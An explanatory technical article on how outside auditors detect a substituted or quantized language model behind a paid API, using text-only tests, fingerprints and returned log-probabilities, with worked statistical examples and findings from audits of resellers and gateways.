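# Log-Probability Tests and Text-Only Tests for Detecting a Substituted Language Model

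## What does a substitution test decide, and what can the auditor see?

Most software that relies on a large language model (a program that continues text, such as GPT-5, Claude or Llama) sends a prompt and a model name through an application programming interface (API) to a company's server, which returns text and bills for it. The company may have developed the model itself, may host a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) anyone can download, or may be a reseller that passes requests on to another company. Nothing in an ordinary reply proves that the named model produced it, so a company can sell one model (the claimed model) and answer with another (the substitute). A substitution test is an outsider's attempt to detect this from the replies.

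Substitution matters particularly to researchers because a safety evaluation covers only the model that answered the test prompts, not a different model served under the same name.

### How a model picks a token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as

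$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The server draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again for the next one.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt "The capital of Australia is". Suppose the model computes logits of 2, 1 and 0.

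| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 | Log-probability (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 | −0.408 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 | −1.408 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 | −2.408 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The last column gives the log-probability, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of the probability at T = 1. A substitute with logits of 1.8, 1.2 and 0 would write "Canberra" with probability 0.583 at T = 1, instead of 0.665. A single reply will very likely look the same from either model, but the logprob of "Canberra" would change from −0.408 to −0.539.

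Even an honest server doesn't return exactly the same output every time. Sampling is random by design, and the logits also vary because a server processes many customers' requests in one batch and sends successive requests to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned logprobs fluctuated around their averages. An auditor therefore has to test whether two outputs plausibly come from the same probability distribution, rather than whether they are identical.

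### The hypothesis under test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state that question as a choice between two hypotheses. Write $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for the probability that the claimed model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ for the same probability at the API. The null hypothesis, an honest provider, is

$$H_0: P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x) \text{ for all prompts } x$$

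and the alternative is that the two differ for some prompt. A test boils the replies down to one number and flags the provider when that number would be rare under the null.

Two rates describe how good such a test is: the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it flags an honest provider, and power, which is the probability that it flags a real substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which is to fix a ceiling on the false-alarm rate in advance, often 5%, and then seek the most power for a given number of paid queries. A test's power rises with the number of queries and falls as the substitute gets closer to the claimed model or answers a smaller share of the requests.

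When most providers are honest, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make a large share of a test's accusations false. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tried one common text-only test on endpoints whose true models they knew. It flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions, which makes its power about 81%. If an auditor ran a test with those rates on 100 endpoints, ten of which substitute models, the expected result would be about eight correct flags and four false ones, so about a third of the flagged endpoints would be honest.

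Rejecting the null does not establish that the provider substituted the model. The null is about output, and a provider can change the output without changing the model, for example by adding hidden instructions (a system prompt), choosing another temperature or returning stored answers. A test built on this narrow null will flag some honest providers that run the right model in an unexpected way. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a wider null, which statisticians call a composite null. It counts a provider as honest if its replies fit the claimed model under any setting from a list of legitimate ones. A pass shows only that this test, with this many queries, found no difference.

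### Identity tests and change tests

An identity test estimates $P_{spec}$ from a reference the auditor trusts and compares the API with it. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy on the auditor's own machine. The weights of GPT-5 and Claude are not public, so auditors of resellers use the developer's official API as the reference. With OpenAI's API as the reference, for example, an auditor can check for substitution by a reseller but not by OpenAI itself.

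A change test compares an API with its own past instead of with a reference. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) states the null hypothesis as $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, meaning that the model's parameters are the same as when the auditor took the first samples. The paper's method needs only returned tokens. It looks for prompts on which the model's top two tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model then visibly shifts which token it returns, and it samples those prompts again later.

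A change test can thus monitor any API, open or closed, and it suits users who mainly care that the model stays the same. But it can't detect a substitution if the provider has served the same substitute from the first day. A flag is also ambiguous, because an update that the developer announced can trigger it as readily as a swap. The same statistic can often be used for both kinds of test. Chauvin and Le Merrer's logprob method compares "a pair of LLM APIs", which may be from two companies or from one company in two different months.

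### Three kinds of evidence

What the auditor compares and what they compare it with are separate questions. Suppose the API in the example above answers "Sydney".

If the API returns logprobs, the reply also lists the log-probabilities of candidate tokens, such as −1.408 for "Sydney" and −0.408 for "Canberra". Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, and APIs that return logprobs usually give only the top k, between 5 and 20 in the sample that Chauvin and Le Merrer's team examined. A returned-logprob test uses these numbers. They carry far more information than one sampled word, but only a minority of APIs offer them, and the suspected provider computes them and could falsify them.

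Without logprobs, the auditor sees only the word "Sydney" and can only compare text with text. The auditor collects many replies from the API and many from the reference, then tests whether the two sets differ, which requires no probabilities from either model. Gao and colleagues devised Model Equality Testing (MET), which Zhang's team used for the error rates above. It measures how often replies agree token by token within each set and across the two. Other text-only methods train a classifier to recognise each model's style, or compare scores on a set of questions.

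The last kind of evidence falls between those two. The auditor runs the returned text through a local copy of the claimed model and records the probability that the copy assigns to the API's token at each position. For "Sydney", the local copy would give a logprob of −1.408 and a rank of 2, meaning that it is the second most probable token in the vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues use these ranks in their test. They take one API reply per prompt, score it by the average logarithm of its token ranks, and check where that score falls among the scores of many replies generated by the local copy. *API-TAIL* also scores returned text this way, but uses probabilities instead of ranks.

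These tests need only text from the API, not logprobs, although papers on them often use terms like "log-likelihood" and "log-rank". The auditor computes every probability and rank on their own machine, which requires the claimed model's weights and the hardware to run it. The tests can therefore be used for open-weight models but not for closed ones, whether or not the API returns logprobs.

### What may stand in for the claimed model

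Cai and colleagues list the main candidates:

- a model from another family, such as Mistral in place of Llama;
- a smaller sibling, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in place of the 405-billion one;
- a quantized copy, which is the claimed model with its weights rounded to fewer bits so that it needs less memory and often runs faster;
- a fine-tuned copy, which is the claimed model after further training on other data.

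Auditors have also tested for older releases of the same model and for versions that skip the step-by-step reasoning the customer paid for. A provider may use any of these to answer all requests or only some. Substituting on only some requests, called partial substitution, is harder to detect.

Papers disagree on whether a quantized copy counts as a substitute. Cai and colleagues treat an 8-bit version as a substitution. *API-TAIL* classes endpoints that advertise the 8-bit format FP8, or state no precision, as honest, and puts those that serve 4-bit weights in a separate group. An endpoint that runs an FP8 copy without saying so is therefore cheating by the first definition but honest by the second, and a test with high power against quantization could be judged excellent or badly calibrated depending on which is used. The provider's disclosure to its customers seems a better criterion than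 the number of bits, but no test can determine from the replies what was disclosed.

A substitution test also cannot show intent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes of the same observation. The cause may be carelessness, as when a host under heavy load reroutes requests to a less busy variant without telling anyone. Faults at the developer can have similar effects. Chauvin and Lalanne's team reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Deception is also possible. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding some of their users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Anthropic competes with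 both firms, so the claim needs independent support.

The choice of test depends on whether the provider is careless or deceptive. A careless provider does nothing to evade the test, so a fixed list of odd-looking prompts may be enough to catch an accidental substitution. The same list may be useless against a deceptive provider, which can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, mix genuine and substitute answers, or stop returning logprobs.

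### Evidence from the market

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer closed models in regions where the developers do not sell them and that do not document where requests go. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers, chose three popular ones, and tested eight models at each, for 24 endpoints in total. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest model was not the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 were closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

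In a check with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, about one of 24 endpoints would be a false mismatch. But the check included only three honest models. In four of the eleven mismatches, the apparent model was also newer or larger than the one advertised, which simple cost-cutting does not explain. Zhang and colleagues say a match supports but does not prove a backend's identity.

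Gemini-2.5-flash matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at the official API to about 37%. The researchers conjecture that the resellers ran the real model with a reduced reasoning budget. If so, an identity check would pass a service that customers would not accept as the same product.

Results are similar for gateways, which put many companies' models behind one API. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, a paper for the ACM Internet Measurement Conference, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers from official APIs and applied them to ten commercial gateways, with 275 responses per model. For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97.09% of responses from the official API, the same share from the best gateway, and 13.09% from the worst. The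 abstract lists silent model substitutions among the findings, but Lin and colleagues write more cautiously of possible substitution when they discuss these figures. They could not see how the gateways routed requests.

The problem persists with newer models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared answers to knowledge questions at 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with official answers. They flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of reseller and model, seven pairs gained or lost a flag. Either some services changed or the test is noisy near its threshold, and the study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

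Neither Wu nor Zhang sampled resellers at random, so the shares they flagged don't estimate how common substitution is across the market, and some resellers show no sign of it. *AgentProv* (2026) compared nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter, a large gateway that discloses its routing, with the same models from OpenAI's own API. Its test found no difference for any of the nine, although it distinguished all 36 pairs of different OpenAI models.

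## How can text alone reveal a different model?

An auditor who has only text must compare collections of replies, because individual replies can differ even when the model is the same. Cai and colleagues tried the simplest check, which is to set the temperature to 0, so that the server always picks the most probable token, and compare the API's reply word for word with one from a local copy. They tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 chat prompts, and the API replies never matched the local ones exactly. They attribute the mismatches to non-deterministic GPU arithmetic and differences between providers' software. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, and every later token depends on the changed one.

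### Model Equality Testing, step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) collects several replies to each prompt from the API and from the reference model, under the same settings, and tests whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

This requires a number for how far apart the collections are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function $k(y,y')$ that measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are. With $P$ for the reference and $Q$ for the API,

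$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = E_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + E_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,E_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The first term is the average similarity between two reference replies, the second is the average similarity between two API replies, and the third uses the average similarity between a reference reply and an API reply. If the reference and API replies have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

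Their preferred kernel is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and padding extends shorter replies to that length. Suppose an auditor sends the prompt "The sea today is" four times to each side and keeps three tokens of each reply.

| Reference | API |
|---|---|
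| cold and grey | blue and calm |
| cold and deep | blue and deep |
| cold but grey | blue but calm |
| dark and grey | wide and calm |

The first two reference replies agree at two positions. The six pairs of reference replies have nine agreements in total, an average of 1.5 per pair, and the pairs of API replies also average 1.5. The 16 pairs that match a reference reply with an API reply have 11 agreements, an average of 0.6875. The estimated MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.6875 = 1.625.

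A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 1.625 is unusually large. The auditor pools the eight replies and computes the MMD for each of the 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. If the provider is honest, the labels "reference" and "API" are arbitrary, so the original division is no more likely than any other to give the largest MMD. Here the original division gives a larger MMD than any other. The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the observed one, which is 1/35, or 0.029. This is below the 5% limit on false alarms, so the test flags the provider. With three replies from each side, there would be only ten divisions, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1 and the test could never flag a provider at that limit.

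Real audits have far too many divisions to list, so a computer shuffles the labels at random many times. For their main results, Gao and colleagues instead drew pairs of collections from the reference alone and compared the observed MMD with the MMDs of those pairs, which takes many more reference replies. They repeated several experiments with permutations in an appendix and found similar power.

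The MMD from the Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, so it cannot distinguish models that differ only in how they combine tokens. Suppose one model writes "cold deep" half the time and "dark grey" otherwise, while another writes "cold grey" half the time and "dark deep" otherwise. Each word has the same frequency at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero, and collecting more samples would not help. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and accept it because kernels without it need much more data. For example, a kernel that counts only identical replies finds almost no matches in a small sample. On one set of Wikipedia prompts, that kernel detected a 4-bit copy in 5% of runs, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel.

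### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models from 2024. Each prompt was a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The test used 250 replies from each side, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. The altered copies had quantized weights or a watermark, which is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. Median power was 77.4% with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%.

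That median covers very different results for individual models, as the power figures in the appendix show.

| Claimed model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |
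| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copies of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B about as often as it flagged unaltered models, which was in 4% to 7% of runs. Its power also depends on the prompts. In one comparison, it caught an 8-bit copy in 11% of runs with English excerpts and in every run with French or Spanish ones. An auditor has no obvious way to know in advance which prompts will work.

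Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so Gao and colleagues compared the replies character by character, which lowers power somewhat. Even so, the test detected every swap between families in every run. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. When Llama-3.1 8B, which is much cheaper to run, replaced the claimed 70B model, power was only 53%.

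Collecting more replies per prompt raised the power of the character-by-character version against an 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30% with ten replies to 96% with fifty. The test also had more than 50% power against a Llama-3 8B that the researchers had fine-tuned for a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Because of the same sensitivity, the test can flag a provider that runs the right model at a different temperature. When Gao and colleagues sampled an unaltered Llama model at temperature 0.5 instead of 1, the test flagged it every time.

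### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies, which served Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, each in the 8B and 70B sizes. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as legitimate, so they rejected an endpoint's output only if it differed from both references at the 1% level. To reduce noise, they repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions led to rejection. A test on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

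Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. The paper is inconsistent about the eleventh. Replicate's Llama-3 70B fails in the main table, but in an appendix table it passes and Amazon's Llama-3 70B fails. Both were close to the 50% cutoff, with rejection rates of 48% and 58%.

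Perplexity's replies varied less than they should have, with three sampled continuations of one prompt all naming the same publisher and year. An altered sampling setting could cause that without any change of model. Whatever the cause, customers had reason to care, because Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved 6% of a set of coding problems, while the 32-bit reference solved 67%. Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge whether a provider is honest, though, because the 16-bit reference, which the audit treats as legitimate, solved only 39%.

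The twenty passes are weaker evidence than the failures. Under the audit's stricter rule, Gao and colleagues report no power against an 8-bit Llama-3 8B and 12% against an 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B. A pass for one of these small models is therefore little evidence against 8-bit quantization, but it does make 4-bit quantization unlikely, since the test caught those copies every time. For the two 70B models, power against 8-bit copies was 100% and 92%. Together.ai passed every test even though it disclosed that it used quantization. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai and state that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

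### Classifiers

A classifier can often identify a model from a single reply. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words of each reply barely lowered the accuracy of such classifiers, so much of the signal comes from word choice. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rewrote or translated the replies.

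Different sizes of the same model are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Qwen2.5 models between 7 and 72 billion parameters, classifier accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers could barely distinguish outputs sampled from one model with different settings, reaching at most 59.6% accuracy. A classifier is therefore less likely than MET to flag a provider over a sampling setting.

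The method is also much less sensitive to quantization. Cai and colleagues report that it had earlier achieved about 98% accuracy between different models and 80% between sizes. They trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using two 8-bit formats. All 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is what random guessing would produce on a test set of 2,000 replies.

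This result differs from MET's perfect score on the 8-bit Llama-3 70B, probably in large part because the two methods use text differently. The classifier judges one reply at a time across thousands of different prompts, so differences in topic can easily hide a slight change in word frequencies. MET compares many replies to the same prompt, position by position, and adds up small differences. The experiments also differed in temperature and quantization software. But when Cai's team ran MET on 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20%.

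### Benchmark scores and asking the model

A benchmark records only whether each reply is right or wrong, which discards most of the information in the text. Cai and colleagues gave four benchmarks to five models and to their 8-bit (FP8) copies, and most of the copies' scores were close to the originals'. Qwen2-72B scored 82.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its FP8 copy scored 81.99%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the FP8 copy of Llama-3-70B scored higher than the original, at 33.21% against 29.55%. The FP8 copy of Llama-3-8B did score lower than the original on a mathematics benchmark, at 15.24% against 20.43%. But an auditor can't count on finding such a drop, and a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on the temperature.

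Asking "Who are you?" works even less well. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their FP8-quantized copies identity questions, 500 times each. The replies named at most the model family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When they asked directly for the parameter count or quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were correct, and the rest included refusals and invented figures.

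Asking a model what it is gives unreliable answers because a model cannot inspect its own weights. It gives its name only because its training included text stating that name, and a developer can use the same text for the 8B and the 70B version. Quantization rounds the weights after training, so the quantized copy keeps the original's self-description. A provider can also change the answer with a hidden instruction. When Cai's team told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in the system prompt that they were LLaMA from Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often, though some replies contradicted the instruction.

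### Fingerprints from very short answers

When asked to choose at random, language models favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models on OpenRouter for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. The full test had ten such tasks in four languages, giving 40 combinations, or cells. Bruckner collected 326,047 responses for $34.44.

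A model's fingerprint is its distribution of answers in each cell. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) over the cells:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a \log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q_a \log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}, \qquad m_a = \frac{p_a+q_a}{2}$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of answer $a$ in the two distributions. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. On a coin-flip question, a model that always says "heads" and one that says it half the time are 0.31 apart.

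The auditor accepts the provider's claim if the distance from the reference fingerprint is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the share of false claims accepted but increases the share of true claims rejected. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two shares are equal. With all 40 cells it was 7.3%, so at that threshold the test would flag about 7 in 100 honest endpoints and miss about 7 in 100 substitutions. The rate was 10.6% with eight cells, which take about 120 queries, and 23.3% with one cell.

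These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. For the true claims, Bruckner compared two halves of the data from the same model and run, whereas an auditor compares separate deployments. Thirty-one of the models had enough data from at least two providers to compare. The median distance between two providers of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between halves of one model's data and 0.463 between different models. In a test across providers, a true claim had a smaller distance than a false one 88% of the time, down from 97.1% in the split-half test. Some of those providers may have altered the model, so part of the drop may reflect real changes rather than false alarms.

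Bruckner argues that quantization should shift the fingerprint but did not test known quantized copies. The study also excludes an important group of current models, those that always reason before they answer, because the method relies on an immediate reply.

Another weakness of the equal error rate is that it uses the threshold that suits the data already collected, which can work badly on new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on the number of tokens that an API counts in a prompt. The fingerprint separated model families perfectly on the models used to develop it. On models held back for a final check, with the threshold fixed, it could judge only half of the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

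Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, instead base their threshold on how often the claimed model's answers change when it is asked again. They ask for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the model knows and keep the questions it answers the same way under different settings. The answers may be wrong, since a mistake the model repeats can also help identify it. The auditor then puts the questions to the reference again and calculates a cautious upper bound $p_0$ on how often its answers differ from its earlier ones. The auditor also counts how many of the suspect API's answers differ from those earlier answers. If $k$ of $n$ answers differ, the p-value is the probability of at least $k$ differences in $n$ independent trials, each with probability $p_0$.

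On 16 commercial endpoints, KBF flagged all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. In a field test on six reseller platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the reference answers had been collected, so text-only tests are affordable even for the newest closed models.

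### Why an altered copy is harder to detect than a different model

The 155 swaps that KBF detected were all between distinct models, and the false claims in Bruckner's test also involved distinct models. Distinct models often have clearly different preferences, which a few replies can reveal. Quantization leaves most preferences in place but shifts the probabilities slightly. The number of replies needed to detect that shift grows with the inverse square of its size.

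Suppose the claimed model answers a prompt with "47" half the time. If a substitute gives that answer 10% of the time, a test needs about 17 answers from each model to reach 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If a quantized copy gives it 48% of the time, the test needs about 9,800 from each. The observed shift is even smaller when only some requests go to the substitute. An auditor can reduce the number of answers needed by combining many prompts, by choosing prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, or by scoring each reply under a local copy of the claimed model.

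A classifier that names a model also has a list to choose from. With five candidates, it succeeds whenever the right one fits best, even if it fits badly. A test for an altered copy has no such list and must determine whether a small distance is larger than an honest deployment would produce. Extra queries reduce the randomness of sampling, but not the real differences between honest deployments, such as different chips or serving software. If those differences are as large as the effect of quantization, a bigger sample makes the test more likely to flag both honest and quantized deployments.

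## How does a test on returned log-probabilities work?

When an API returns logprobs, a single reply gives a token's probability directly, so sampling randomness doesn't affect the comparison. A simple identity test is to check whether the API's logprobs match those of a local copy of the claimed model. Identical weights should produce identical logprobs, so any difference would reveal a substitute.

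Cai and colleagues found in a controlled test that identical weights produce different logprobs in different set-ups. They ran the same model with two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, in several versions and on two kinds of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H100. Each set-up answered chat prompts at temperature 0, and the researchers compared the logprobs of the first 20 tokens that the replies shared. The values differed even for early tokens. The paper plots these differences for individual replies and gives no error rates. The results show that a test for exact equality would flag honest providers, but not how much tolerance a better test needs.

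### Rounding and batch size

The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores each value with a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its logits from sums of thousands of terms, one layer after another, so adding the terms in a different order leads to slightly different logprobs.

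*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes the common explanation that the order varies because a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable sequence. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit.

According to the article, the real cause is the changing size of the batch of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, can give each core whole sums to compute. Doing this with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results at the end, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, which the auditor can neither see nor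 control, so the same prompt can return different logprobs from one second to the next.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Log-probabilities can vary long before the text does, because a small change in probability alters the text only where the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability.

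A provider could remove this source of noise with kernels that always add numbers in the same order. With such kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. But they also slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller Qwen model. An auditor can therefore expect noisy logprobs from most honest providers.

The size of the noise also depends on the token's probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on Nvidia and Huawei chips. In all four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less.

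Unlikely tokens are not stable in a logprob test, though. If rounding shifts one token's logit by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the other logits alone, the token's probability $p$ and its logprob change by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta \ln p \approx (1-p)\,\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a token with probability 0.5 rises by 0.0125 in probability and 0.025 in logprob. A token with probability 0.001 rises by only 0.00005 in probability, but by almost the full 0.05 in logprob. The same formulas apply when a substitute shifts the logits. The logprobs of unlikely tokens therefore magnify both the noise and the signal, and a test has to separate the two by averaging.

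### Serving software

Averaging works for noise that changes from request to request, but serving software can also shift the logprobs the same way every time. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran five open-weight models on five inference engines (programs that load a model's weights and generate text), including vLLM, and compared each engine with Hugging Face Transformers. Every run used the same 16-bit precision, prompts and GPU, with the temperature set to 0 and requests sent one at a time.

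On most engines, the logprob of the top token typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01, or about 1% of the token's probability. Models that reason before they answer showed larger differences, with occasional spikes. These figures cover only the most probable token at each position before the texts diverged. Based on the formulas above, the logprobs of less likely tokens probably differ by more.

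The effect on finished answers could be large. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems on Transformers but 61.87% on Ollama, a popular engine for running models on personal computers. Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to two default settings. Ollama added a hidden token to the start of the prompt, even with the option that should have prevented this, and it penalised repeated words. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67. A provider could run the right weights without knowing that either default was active.

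Correcting the defaults did not make the engines agree. Many engines store the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way, which changes the rounding by splitting the computation differently. Engines also differ in the precision of intermediate sums and in which token they pick when two are tied. When Pape and colleagues compared the engines layer by layer, they found small differences that accumulated rather than a single faulty layer.

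The number format also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied between runs. The standard deviation was 1.92 percentage points in BF16 and practically zero in FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 keeps more significant digits. Either is an ordinary choice for an honest provider.

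### Logprob tracking, step by step

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and colleagues, treats each returned log-probability (logprob) as a noisy measurement and compares averages. Its method, logprob tracking, is mainly a test for whether a model has changed.

The auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for one output token, and records the top-k logprobs for that token. The auditor repeats this $N$ times for each of the two APIs, or $N$ times in each of two periods for the same API. Such a short prompt is enough because changes like fine-tuning and quantization typically affect weights throughout the model, so almost any prompt reveals them. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest performed only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

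Suppose an API returns the top two logprobs, and an auditor sends four requests in June and four in July. The most probable next tokens are "y", "=" and "+". In June, "=" and "+" are almost tied for second, so noise determines which of them appears in the list.

| Request | "y" | "=" | "+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | −0.70 | −1.50 | *−1.50* |
| June 2 | −0.72 | −1.52 | *−1.52* |
| June 3 | −0.71 | *−1.51* | −1.51 |
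| June 4 | −0.71 | −1.51 | *−1.51* |
| July 1 | −0.80 | *−1.30* | −1.30 |
| July 2 | −0.82 | *−1.32* | −1.32 |
| July 3 | −0.81 | *−1.31* | −1.31 |
| July 4 | −0.81 | *−1.31* | −1.31 |

The auditor imputed, or filled in, the values in italics because the API did not return them. A token missing from a top-k list cannot have a higher logprob than the lowest one on the list, so the method uses that lowest value, though the true value may be well below it. In the example, "=" seems to become more probable in July, but it may have stayed the same or become less probable. Imputed values can overstate or understate a real change, but they don't raise the false-alarm rate, because the rule treats both months alike.

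The auditor next averages each token's logprobs within each month and takes the mean absolute difference between the averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of distinct tokens across all the lists, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two months. In the example, the averages are −0.71, −1.51 and −1.51 in June and −0.81, −1.31 and −1.31 in July. The differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, so $S$ is 0.167.

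A permutation test, as in Model Equality Testing, then gives the p-value. Swapping one June reply for one July reply halves $S$ to about 0.08, and none of the other 34 divisions of the eight replies reaches the original 0.167. The p-value is therefore 1/35, or 0.029 again.

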